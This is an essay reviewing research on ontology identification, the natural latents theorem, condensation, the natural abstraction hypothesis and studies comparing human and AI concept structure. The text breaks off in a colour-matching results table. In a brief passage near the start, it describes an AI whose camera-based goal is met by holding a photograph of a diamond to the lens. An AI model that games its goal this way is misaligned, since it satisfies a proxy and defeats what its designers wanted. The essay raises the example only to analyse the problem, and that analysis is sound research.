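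The AI then discovers from experiments that atoms have nuclei. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and no basic objects numbered 6. If the goal returns zero when there are no such objects, every plan scores zero under the new theory. But if the AI still gives the old theory a one-in-a-million chance of being true, it will make all its decisions as if that theory were true, because only then do its actions affect the count.

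An AI allowed to use only atomic models would look for the simplest atomic explanation of its experiments. That might be a giant computer, made of atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the AI's sensors. In that case, the AI would try to make diamond in the world outside that computer, and it's hard to guess what it would do.

A chemist who learned about nuclei would conclude that carbon atoms are the ones with six protons, and keep working with carbon as before. Ontology identification is the problem of getting an AI to do the same, by finding in its new model whatever its goal referred to in the old one. The problem can arise long before the AI discovers any physics, because an AI that reorganises its model to save computation might change how it represents carbon, and its programmers might no longer know where in the model to find it.

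Even a perfect search would leave some cases undecided. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight. The old goal didn't distinguish them, so someone has to decide whether diamond made from carbon-14 counts. That decision matters little, but people face a similar question when they ask whether a chimpanzee is enough like a person to deserve the same protection. Sotala illustrated this difficulty with the forbidden rectangle.

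Defining the AI's goal in terms of its sensors would avoid the problem, because the sensors stay the same when its model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) finds this unsatisfactory because sensor readings are only a proxy for what people care about. An AI whose goal was to make its camera show diamonds could succeed by holding a photograph of one in front of the lens.

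### Matching an old model to a new one

De Blanc proposes translating the goal automatically by linking each state in the new model to states in the old one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action, a table *T* gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The translation is a matrix *φ*. Each column represents a new state and gives the probabilities of its possible counterparts in the old model. Another matrix, written *φ*⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, translates from old to new.

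A good translation lets each model simulate the other. One can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the old table, and translating the result back. So *φ*⁻¹*T*₀*φ* should be close to *T*₁, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The sensor predictions should match too, so *A*₀*φ* should be close to *A*₁. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, does the same in the other direction, and looks for the matrices that minimize the total. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts, weighted by their probabilities.

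In de Blanc's test, an agent models its world as a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and detect whether it is at either end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the best translation between the two models by making small changes and keeping those that helped. It matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. With this translation, the agent would still go to the right-hand end. But the search got stuck on different answers depending on where it started, and this was the best of ten runs.

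Sometimes even a perfect search could not determine which match is correct. Suppose a robot's model contains an east room and a west room that look identical, and its only action is to walk into the other room. Its goal is to be in the east room. A new model also has two identical-looking rooms, A and B. The robot can match east with A and west with B, or east with B and west with A. Either way, the total mismatch is zero, because each model then predicts the other perfectly. Giving every match a probability of one half raises the mismatch to 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, because the robot would then be unsure where each step led. Under De Blanc's criterion, the robot should therefore pick one of the two exact matches, but the criterion gives it no basis for choosing between them.

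A sensor could break the tie. If a light detector reads "bright" 90 percent of the time in the east room and in room A, but only 10 percent of the time in the other two rooms, the wrong match has a total mismatch of about 7. The robot's memory of starting in the east room might also help, but the criterion doesn't use it because it compares only the structure of the models.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it to start a discussion. It assumes that the sensors and actions never change, and it takes too much computation for large models. It also requires programmers to understand the old model well enough to write a goal in it, which they usually can't do for a model that a neural network has learned. The best available match may still be bad, so the method doesn't guarantee that the goal keeps its meaning.

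### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that a translation must exist under certain conditions. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some data but explain the data with different latent variables. Alice and Bob also agree on how to divide the data into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that an agent infers to explain what it does observe. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

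- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the parts are independent, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). Λ explains everything that the parts have to do with each other.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Anyone can measure it from one region of the gas or from another, and once they know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region.

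The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to *X*₁ and *X*₂ and that both their latents satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Bob's latent may contain any amount of extra detail. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

To see why, suppose that Alice can work out her latent from either part of the data. The parts then share that information, and Bob's latent must contain everything they share because it satisfies mediation. Conversely, suppose that Alice's latent must be a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. Bob could use the complete record of *X*₁, which satisfies mediation because someone who knows *X*₁ has nothing left to learn about it. He could equally use *X*₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function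 of each part, so she can work it out from either one.

Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for error. They measure uncertainty by entropy, *H*, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for something certain. If each part of the data leaves at most *ε*ᵣ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent Λᴬ, and Bob's latent Λᴮ fails mediation by at most *ε*ₘ bits, then

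*H*(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ *ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ.

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, and people flip it 20 times in the morning and 20 times in the afternoon. Alice's latent is the coin's bias. Once she knows it, the morning's results don't help her predict the afternoon's any better, so mediation holds exactly.

Alice can nearly always tell the bias from one batch of 20 flips by checking whether it has more heads or more tails. If the coin favours tails, the chance of 11 or more heads is 0.056 percent, and the chance of exactly ten is 0.20 percent. If she guesses when there is a tie, she will get the bias wrong about 0.16 percent of the time. On average, a batch reduces her uncertainty about the bias from one bit to 0.0056 bits.

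If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, it therefore leaves at most 2 × 0.0056, or about 0.011, bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Someone who knew only Bob's latent and how to use it could then guess the bias with an error rate of at most 0.6 percent. The guarantee holds whether Bob thinks in terms of where the coin's weight is or just remembers every flip from the morning.

Now suppose that Alice's latent is the bias together with the result of the first flip. Mediation still holds, but the afternoon's flips can't reveal how the first flip of the morning landed. Even if the bias is known, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about that flip remain. If Bob's latent is only the bias, he can't recover this part of Alice's. A latent that always has the same value can be recovered from either batch, but it fails mediation because it doesn't explain why both batches tend to favour the same side.

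The example works well partly because the coin has only two possible biases. If the bias could be any number from 0 to 1, a batch of 20 flips would determine it only to within about 0.1, so the exact bias would fail redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell work through a case like this with batches of 1,000 flips, replacing the exact bias with whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch. Knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the other, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair, and the theorem then gives a bound of about 0.12 bits.

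Neither example contains an exact natural latent. Any result in one batch can occur with any result in the other, so the only latent that can be determined with certainty from each batch alone is a constant, and a constant fails mediation. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains why this is normal. An exact natural latent requires two older measures of what variables have in common to be equal, and they usually aren't. One is the size of the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, and the other is the amount of information that can be recovered exactly from each variable alone. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. The theorem's practical value therefore depends on how small the errors are.

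The guarantee also depends on the definition of redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a weaker definition, which allows a latent to contain some randomness of its own. They believed they had proved that whenever such a latent exists, there is also one that is determined by the data. They later added a note to their post introducing the paper, saying that the proof had a fatal flaw.

### Whether people and AIs agree closely enough

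The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree only about the data being modeled. A person and an AI that make the same weather predictions could have a guaranteed translation for "storm" even if they disagree about how proteins fold. But their predictions about the shared data must match exactly, because the theorem allows some error only in mediation and redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Alice is almost sure that a cable copies a million-bit message perfectly. Bob is almost sure that the cable is broken and its output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion, or 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, so the latents differ by a million bits.

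Several readers replied that this shows a fault in the measure, since Alice and Bob expect completely different things from the cable. Alice and Bob could also settle their disagreement quickly, because every bit that arrives correctly doubles the odds that Alice is right. After 50 correct bits Bob would be at even odds, and 60 would convince him. This is a good defence of the theorem for agents who have seen the same evidence. It is less reassuring about an AI that has seen a little more than we have, because it means 60 bits of evidence can completely change the concepts someone uses. One reader compared this to neuroscientists adopting a new theory of the brain after a single decisive experiment.

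Wentworth and Lorell partly solve the problem. For the cable, they construct different natural latents. These still disagree by about a million bits, but their implications for the data differ by only about 100 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell later proved that this construction always gives some bound, although the bound loosens as the number of parts increases.

Alice and Bob must also be looking at the same data, which is a strong assumption for an AI whose senses differ from ours. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. For example, Bob's latent might be an encrypted record of the morning's flips. Alice's latent would still be a function of that record, but nobody could calculate the function without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem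 also doesn't resolve Quine's problem, because "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" determine each other and so count as the same latent.

### Whether harm and consent qualify

The theorem is encouraging for the diamond-making AI. A small piece of a crystal is enough to show that the whole crystal is diamond, and knowing that it is diamond explains most of what distant pieces have in common. If a new physical theory makes the same predictions about those pieces and explains how they are related, its latents must determine which crystals are diamond. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the robot's two rooms, because the robot's sensor readings never reveal which room it is in.

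Consent is a harder case. Suppose investigators want to know whether a patient agreed to an operation, and they have a recording of the consultation and an interview from the following week. Suppose also that half of such patients really consented and that each source gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Each source then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about consent, so under the theorem an AI's latent could leave as much as 0.94 bits. A guess based on that latent could be wrong 47 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If each source were right 99 percent of the time, the maximum error rate would fall to about 8 percent.

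A weak guarantee doesn't mean that translation fails, so the AI might still have an excellent concept of consent. Combining more evidence can help, just as a batch of coin flips shows more than a single flip. But some of what matters may leave few traces. A frightened patient and a willing one might sign the same form and give the same answers afterwards. One reader, commenting on *Natural latents*, the paper's discussion page, points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

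Perhaps only the general category needs to be natural. Someone who has seen several dogs has a good idea of what dogs are like, and would have much the same idea after seeing several others, even if they can't tell whether an animal in the distance is a dog or a wolf. The general features of consent could similarly be learned from many separate cases. This seems plausible for clear cases of agreement and refusal, but doubtful where people disagree about what consent requires, because people would then learn different concepts from different sets of cases.

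Harm probably varies even more. A broken leg shows up both on an X-ray and in how someone walks, so it comes close to satisfying redundancy. Whether an insult harmed someone may depend on feelings they never express, and whether a risky but fulfilling life was harmful depends partly on values. The theorem offers little help with such cases, including many where people would most want an AI to understand them correctly.

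### The natural abstraction hypothesis

How often the conditions hold in practice is an empirical question. Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. The theorem gives some reason to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a mind with limited capacity could save effort by using it to predict one part of the world from another. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so it is useful to a mind that can't rely on any single observation.

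Wentworth and Lorell also point to how children learn language. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, even though those examples could fit a huge number of meanings. They must therefore have ruled out most of those meanings before hearing the word. This is good evidence that human minds converge on similar concepts, but humans have similar brains and needs, so an AI might not converge on them too.

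That is the main objection in Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), which argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. Harwood imagines a game on a six-by-six grid of squares, each randomly black or white. A player moves around the grid changing the squares' colours. One player gets points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white border around a black centre. If both have limited memory, the first will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "centre". The players see the same grid and have the same abilities, and differ only in their goals.

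Wentworth replied that minds with different goals should converge on the same concepts if they are capable enough to pursue many kinds of goals, and that finding they don't would be among the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. A weaker or more specialised mind would use only some of the natural concepts. Differences in senses matter less as minds become more capable. Humans can't see radio waves, for example, but they developed a concept of them once they were capable enough.

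Harwood's game is an extreme case. Its squares start out random, so knowing one part of the grid doesn't help you predict another. The grid's only natural latent is therefore an empty one, and all the players' concepts have to come from their goals. The real world has much more structure, but people still have many concepts that depend on what they want. A weed is roughly a plant that a gardener doesn't want, and an AI that studied only plants would have no reason to group weeds together. An AI that modelled gardeners would, because the plants a gardener pulls up on Monday and the ones she complains about on Tuesday are both evidence of what she counts as a weed. An AI's model of people could therefore contain concepts that the rest of its model of the world would never need.

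Critics have also questioned how much of the case the mathematics supports. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lang, Jenner and Chan separated the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical definition captures them. They wrote out proofs of several results and criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to AI alignment. Wentworth largely agreed that several of the main claims lacked theoretical support. The 2025 theorem provides some of that support, but it doesn't show that trained systems use natural latents.

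*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) describes a general limitation of information theory. It can specify what information a representation preserves without specifying how a mind organises or combines that information. Two agents could have equivalent latents for "consent" and "surgery" and still combine them differently.

### Condensation

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, addresses part of that problem by considering many concepts at once. It treats a set of concepts as a filing system. Each concept has a scope, which is the set of data items it is about. Answering a question about some items requires reading every concept whose scope includes any of them. A good system keeps the reading required for any such question as short as possible.

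Kirchner (2026) gives a small example in *Elementary condensation*. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The topic is one bit of information, and each word choice within that topic adds one more. The table shows how many bits one must read under three filing systems.

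| Question | Each word stored separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | Least possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Storing the words separately repeats the topic with each word. If the topic is filed under only two of the words, the third needs its own copy. Only the system that files the topic under all three words reaches the minimum for every question. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation.

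Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data must largely agree. For each group of items, the concepts filed under that group or under any larger group containing it hold the same information in both systems. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which a single concept covers all the items. Condensation can also describe concepts that cover only some of the items, such as a group of similar clusters within a larger set.

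Perfect condensation is also hard to achieve, because any single item must determine every concept that covers it, as the word "dog" reveals that the topic is animals. If we replace "dog" and "hammer" with "crane", which is both a bird and a machine, a single "crane" no longer reveals the topic, so perfect condensation is impossible. Eisenstat has a version of the theorem for imperfect cases, but information can then leak between neighbouring concepts, and the agreement becomes harder to state.

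*Research directions in condensation* (2026) discusses where the agreement weakens. One example is a random walk, in which a point moves one step up or down at a time. One agent might summarise a long walk by its position at steps 250, 500 and 750, and another by its position at steps 230, 480 and 770. Neither summary contains an exact equivalent of the other's middle position, though each agent can estimate the other's numbers from several of its own. A picture of a tree raises a similar problem, because the shapes of the tree and of a large branch are too close in scale to separate cleanly. The post calls for more natural examples in which the theory does give strong agreement, since the main one so far involves sums of biased dice.

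Researchers have done little testing on real AI systems. Kirchner used the condensation score to compare methods of extracting concepts from small language models. The methods included a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into many components of which only a few are active at a time, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. It also did better on the openings of children's stories. But principal component analysis did better when the model had to recognise which of 50 words had been repeated, because the sparse autoencoder split that one concept into a separate yes-or-no component for each word. Kirchner did not test whether two systems with good scores find the same concepts, and suggests doing so by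 training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing the results.

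## How closely machine categories match human ones

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that people and AI systems will group ordinary things in similar ways. Researchers can test this by giving people and models the same items to sort, rate or describe. They find a fairly good match for everyday objects and a much poorer one for abstract words, but the results depend heavily on how they ask the question and what they count as agreement.

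### The odd-one-out task

Much of the research on objects uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants see three pictures and choose the object that is least like the other two. Nobody tells them what to judge by, so their choice depends a lot on which objects appear together. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair if the third object is a table, because both are food. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine.

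More than 12,000 people recruited online have judged 4.7 million of these triplets, about 0.4 percent of all the possible ones. From their choices, a program can work out which properties they seem to be using. It gives each object a weight on each of several dozen dimensions, with no negative weights and as many zeros as possible. The similarity *S* of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights. The predicted probability that people will pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

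exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)].

The program adjusts the weights until these predictions fit the choices. Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and drink. The tomato has a weight of 1 on food, the milk and the wine have 1 on both, and the table has 0 on both. The tomato and the milk have a similarity of 1, and each has a similarity of 0 with the table, so the table is the odd one out with probability e/(e + 2), or 58 percent. If the wine replaces the table, the milk and the wine have a similarity of 2, and the tomato is the odd one out with the same probability. In the real model, researchers name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

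People often disagree about which of three objects is the odd one out. A knife, a table and a candelabra, for example, have no obvious answer. If 60 percent of people chose the knife, 30 percent the table and 10 percent the candelabra, the best possible prediction would still be wrong 40 percent of the time. To measure this disagreement, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that the highest possible accuracy is therefore about 67 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

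### The properties people and models use

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models. GPT-3.5 received a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early Google model, received the pictures. The researchers then derived 66 dimensions for each model, to match the number an earlier study had found for people. The correlation with a human dimension was above 0.4 for 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's.

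Both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics, as people do, but neither had one for red or black. The models also drew some finer distinctions, such as GPT-3.5's separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell these apart too, and may just be treating them all as food in this task. The threshold for matching dimensions is lenient, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 percent of their variance.

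GPT-3.5 had little chance to use colour because it was given descriptions of kinds of object, which may not mention colour. But Gemini was given the pictures and still had no dimensions for particular colours. People also drew on more properties at once. Du and colleagues needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object to explain nearly all of people's choices, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

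Networks trained only on images have the opposite bias. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, which was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It can't answer questions, so they calculated its choices from its activations, pairing the two most similar pictures in each triplet. The resulting similarity matrix had a correlation of 0.55 with the human one. For individual dimensions, the correlation reached 0.80 for the best matches and declined gradually for the rest.

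Two experts then judged whether each dimension was about what things are or how they look, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most of the human dimensions were about what things are, while VGG-16's were more often about appearance or a mixture of the two. Its animal dimension, for example, gave low weights to some animals and high weights to cages and wire mesh. Looking only at the highest-scoring pictures, which is the usual way to interpret a dimension, would have missed this because those pictures fitted the label well.

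In a sizeable fraction of triplets, the network and the people made the same choice for different reasons, as with the fruits grouped by taste or by colour. Across the two studies, people relied on appearance more than a language model did and less than an image classifier did. The visual bias seems to depend on what a model learned from. Mahner and colleagues found a weaker bias in CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions.

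### Whether a model's answers reflect its representations

Du and colleagues relied on models' answers, and Mahner and colleagues on a network's internal activations. The two methods can give different results. When Du and colleagues tried both on Qwen2-VL, a model that takes text and pictures, the similarities from its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human ones, and those from its activations only 0.42. But the activations came from the part of the model that processes images, whereas its answers also drew on the part that processes language, so the gap is not good evidence that the model talks like a person but represents objects differently.

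Llama 3.1, which takes only text, allows a fairer comparison. Its answers correlated with human judgements at 0.51 and its activations at 0.49, but the answers and activations correlated with each other at only 0.55. They therefore match human judgements about equally well, but in partly different ways.

The type of question matters too. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared three ways of asking about the same concepts: listing features, rating pairs and judging triplets. People's answers implied much the same structure each time, but the structure implied by a language model's answers depended more on the task. People's similarity judgements also largely agreed between scenes and captions in *Representations in vision and language converge*, where 63 participants judged 100 scenes and, separately, 100 captions describing them.

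### Training models towards human judgements

Training can improve a poor match. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained image networks to judge similarity more as people do.

1. They took an existing image network and fitted a linear transformation of its activations to the THINGS data, so that it predicted people's choices and how divided people would be. This "teacher" matched 61.7 percent of human choices, against a ceiling of 66.7 percent.
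2. The teacher answered ten million new odd-one-out questions about photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled images.
3. They trained other image networks to reproduce the teacher's answers, including its uncertainty.

To test the networks, the researchers collected new human judgements on three types of triplet. The table shows how often the networks gave the same answer as most people.

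| Type of triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Testing a category's boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the extra training, the networks were good at grouping pictures by category. They were much worse at relating broad categories to each other, and the weakest did little better than guessing. One network placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the extra training, it placed lizards near other animals.

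A network can score higher than people because the majority's answer counts as correct. If three people out of five choose the lizard, a network that also chooses it gets full marks, while the other two people get none. So the trained networks were better than a typical person at predicting the majority's answer. Their uncertainty also became more like people's: on triplets from very different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

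The teacher's success suggests that the original network already had most of the information that people use, but weighted it differently from the way they do. A linear transformation can rescale and recombine a network's existing numbers, but it can't extract anything new from a picture.

After the change, the networks did better in 32 of 40 tests that required them to learn new categories from a single labelled example of each. Training on human judgements also helped more than adding language did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handles both text and images, did about as well as the better image networks had before the extra training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than they did after it.

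But the method teaches a network what most people would say and does nothing to preserve a minority's categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgements contain mistakes an engineer might not want to copy.

### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Networks can resemble people more closely without training on anyone's similarity judgements. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch on ImageNet, changing only the number of classes. To create the classes, they found the directions in which an existing network's activations varied most, then split the images into equal halves along each direction in turn, so that three splits gave eight classes. When the existing network was CLIP, the first split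 roughly separated natural objects from manufactured ones.

A network trained on these eight classes matched human similarity judgements on THINGS better than one trained on the usual 1,000, with a closer match for 82 percent of the objects. It also did better than every ready-made network Mehta and Bonner tested, including CLIP and Meta's much larger DINOv3. Even when trained on only 10,000 images, networks with coarse classes did better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

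One explanation is that training on 1,000 classes rewards a network as much for separating a beagle from a basset hound as for separating a beagle from a bus, so it doesn't need to represent the two dogs as similar. A network trained on eight broad classes has to learn what very different-looking members of each class have in common, and people rely heavily on broad groups in the odd-one-out task.

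The choice of classes matters, however. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, the networks matched brain activity less well than an untrained network did. The successful classes reflected what the existing network had learned in its own training, which for CLIP included millions of captions written by people. The rule for assigning labels therefore contained far more information than the label on each image, which held at most three bits.

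Two further results show that people's labels were not always essential. Eight classes derived from DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, also worked. Eight classes that the researchers defined by hand, using the distinctions natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, worked too, though slightly less well than the CLIP classes. These results give reasonable support to the natural abstraction hypothesis for broad groups of objects, because the main ways images vary seem to match distinctions that people make. The support would be stronger if the images were a random sample of the world, but people took the photographs and chose which ones to include.

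The score also favours broad groups. It compares the whole similarity matrix, in which most pairs of objects come from different categories, so a network can score well by separating animals from vehicles. It is a poor measure of whether the network relates a lemon to a grapefruit as a person does. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising particular kinds of object takes further learning and suggest that a network could learn the broad classes first.

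### Comparisons with the brain

Researchers also compare models with recordings of brain activity, which avoids relying on what people say, but the result depends on the method. Du and colleagues used two methods to compare their dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. With RSA, applied to one small region of the brain after another, GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60 percent as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85 percent. The second method fits a formula that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the dimensions. By this measure, GPT-3.5's dimensions did 90 percent as well as the human ones, and Gemini's nearly equalled them. The formula can give more weight to whichever dimensions help, so a model that has the right information in the wrong proportions can score higher than it does with RSA.

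Mehta and Bonner found a similar difference. Under RSA, networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in the higher visual areas of both humans and macaques. With a fitted formula, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network on the human data, and networks trained on 32 classes matched it.

The match also depends on which brain region and network layer are compared. In the first visual area of the macaque brain, an untrained network with random weights matched best, so some of the resemblance there must come from how such networks are connected. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, the layer that best matched people's behaviour was always the last one in one type of network and often a middle one in another. Ranking the networks by their last layer would therefore give a different order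 from ranking them by their best layer.

### Typical members and compact categories

Human categories have an internal structure, in which some members are better examples than others. Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models have this structure too. They used psychologists' data from the 1970s on 1,049 items in 34 categories, and took the activations for each item from more than 40 models. They then used *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the activations into as many groups as there were human categories.

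The models' groups agreed fairly well with the human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layers. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, so size was not decisive. The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, the correlation between how typical people consider an item and how close it is to its category in the model was below 0.2.

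Shani and colleagues explain this as a difference in priorities. They give each way of grouping items a cost, which is the amount of information the groups preserve about individual items plus a multiple of the spread within the groups. For *N* items in groups of sizes *n*, the first part is

log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*.

Eight items in a single group take 0 bits, because knowing the group doesn't narrow down which item you have. Two groups of four take 1 bit, and eight separate items take 3. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's activation and the centre of its group. Larger groups use fewer bits but usually have more spread. By this measure, the models' groups are more efficient than people's categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep details that make their concepts more flexible.

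The conclusion about efficiency is less secure than the typicality result. The formula measures spread in the model's own space, and *k*-means looks for groups with little spread in that space, so human categories would probably look inefficient by this standard even if they were perfectly efficient for people. The main typicality scores use each word's activations as it enters the network, before any later layer has processed it. Later layers might therefore represent robins as typical birds even if this test shows little sign of it.

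### Abstract words

Abstract concepts such as justice are harder to compare because they can't be shown in pictures. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used a task in which people list the properties, situations or associations that a word brings to mind. For "art", someone might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. The researchers asked 21 language models for four properties of each of 293 abstract nouns, and made each request ten times.

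Another model sorted the properties into four types: things people sense or do, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. This gives the percentage of each word's properties that belong to each type. For each type, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the models' percentages with people's across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. The best model scored 0.37, and the researchers estimated that two groups of people would score about 0.97 against each other.

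The score measures whether the same words bring up the same types of property, regardless of how common each type is overall. Suppose emotions make up 60 percent of people's answers for one word, 30 percent for another and none for a third. A model with 20, 10 and 0 percent would correlate perfectly with people, even though emotions came up a third as often in its answers. Models' answers therefore differ from people's in two separate ways. They contain fewer inner states and more verbal associations, and each type of property comes up for different words.

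The participants had responded to German words and the models to English translations, which may explain part of the gap. But a second experiment, with different words and types of property, gave almost the same result, with scores of 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. When human coders rechecked the sorting for three models, the average score changed by only about 0.01. The ceiling of 0.97 is harder to interpret because it compares the averages of two groups. One person's list would match a group's average much less closely, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model is unlike any human. The stronger evidence of a difference is that the models resembled each other more than they resembled people, even though different companies had made them.

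Larger models were not reliably better at listing properties, but they were better at rating how strongly 751 nouns related to 14 topics such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a ceiling of about 0.89. Models therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about how people experience these concepts, but they don't include it in their lists as people do unless asked. Listing properties may be the more relevant task for an AI that has to recognise on its own when a plan raises a moral issue.

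Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of language models. The match was best for features that don't involve the senses, worse for sensory ones, and worst for those involving bodily movement. Models that had also learned from images did better on visual features. The weaker match on sensory features fits the missing colours in GPT-3.5's dimensions, and the improvement from images suggests that more varied training data would close some of the gap between models and people.

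### Guessing the colour of a word

Researchers can use colour to compare concrete and abstract words on a single scale. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) used a board game with 480 coloured squares. They recruited 325 people, excluded nine who reported colour blindness, and asked each participant to choose squares for 15 words from a list of 100. They also tested 162 CLIP-type networks, which can calculate how well a word matches each square.

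A network failed on a word if its best match fell outside the region where about 95 percent of human answers should lie. To get a comparable rate for people, the researchers tested each person's answer against everyone else's. The table shows the failure rates for people and for two families of networks, 94 with the classic CLIP design and ten with the more compact MobileCLIP design.

| Type of word | People | Classic CLIP | MobileCLIP |
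|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Animals | 16% | 21% | 9% |
| Plants | 13% | 12% | 10% |
| Minerals | 15% | 13% | 4% |
| Environment | 16% | 31% | 19% |
| Subjective | 19% | 26% | 13% |
| Pop culture | 20% | 29% | 21% |

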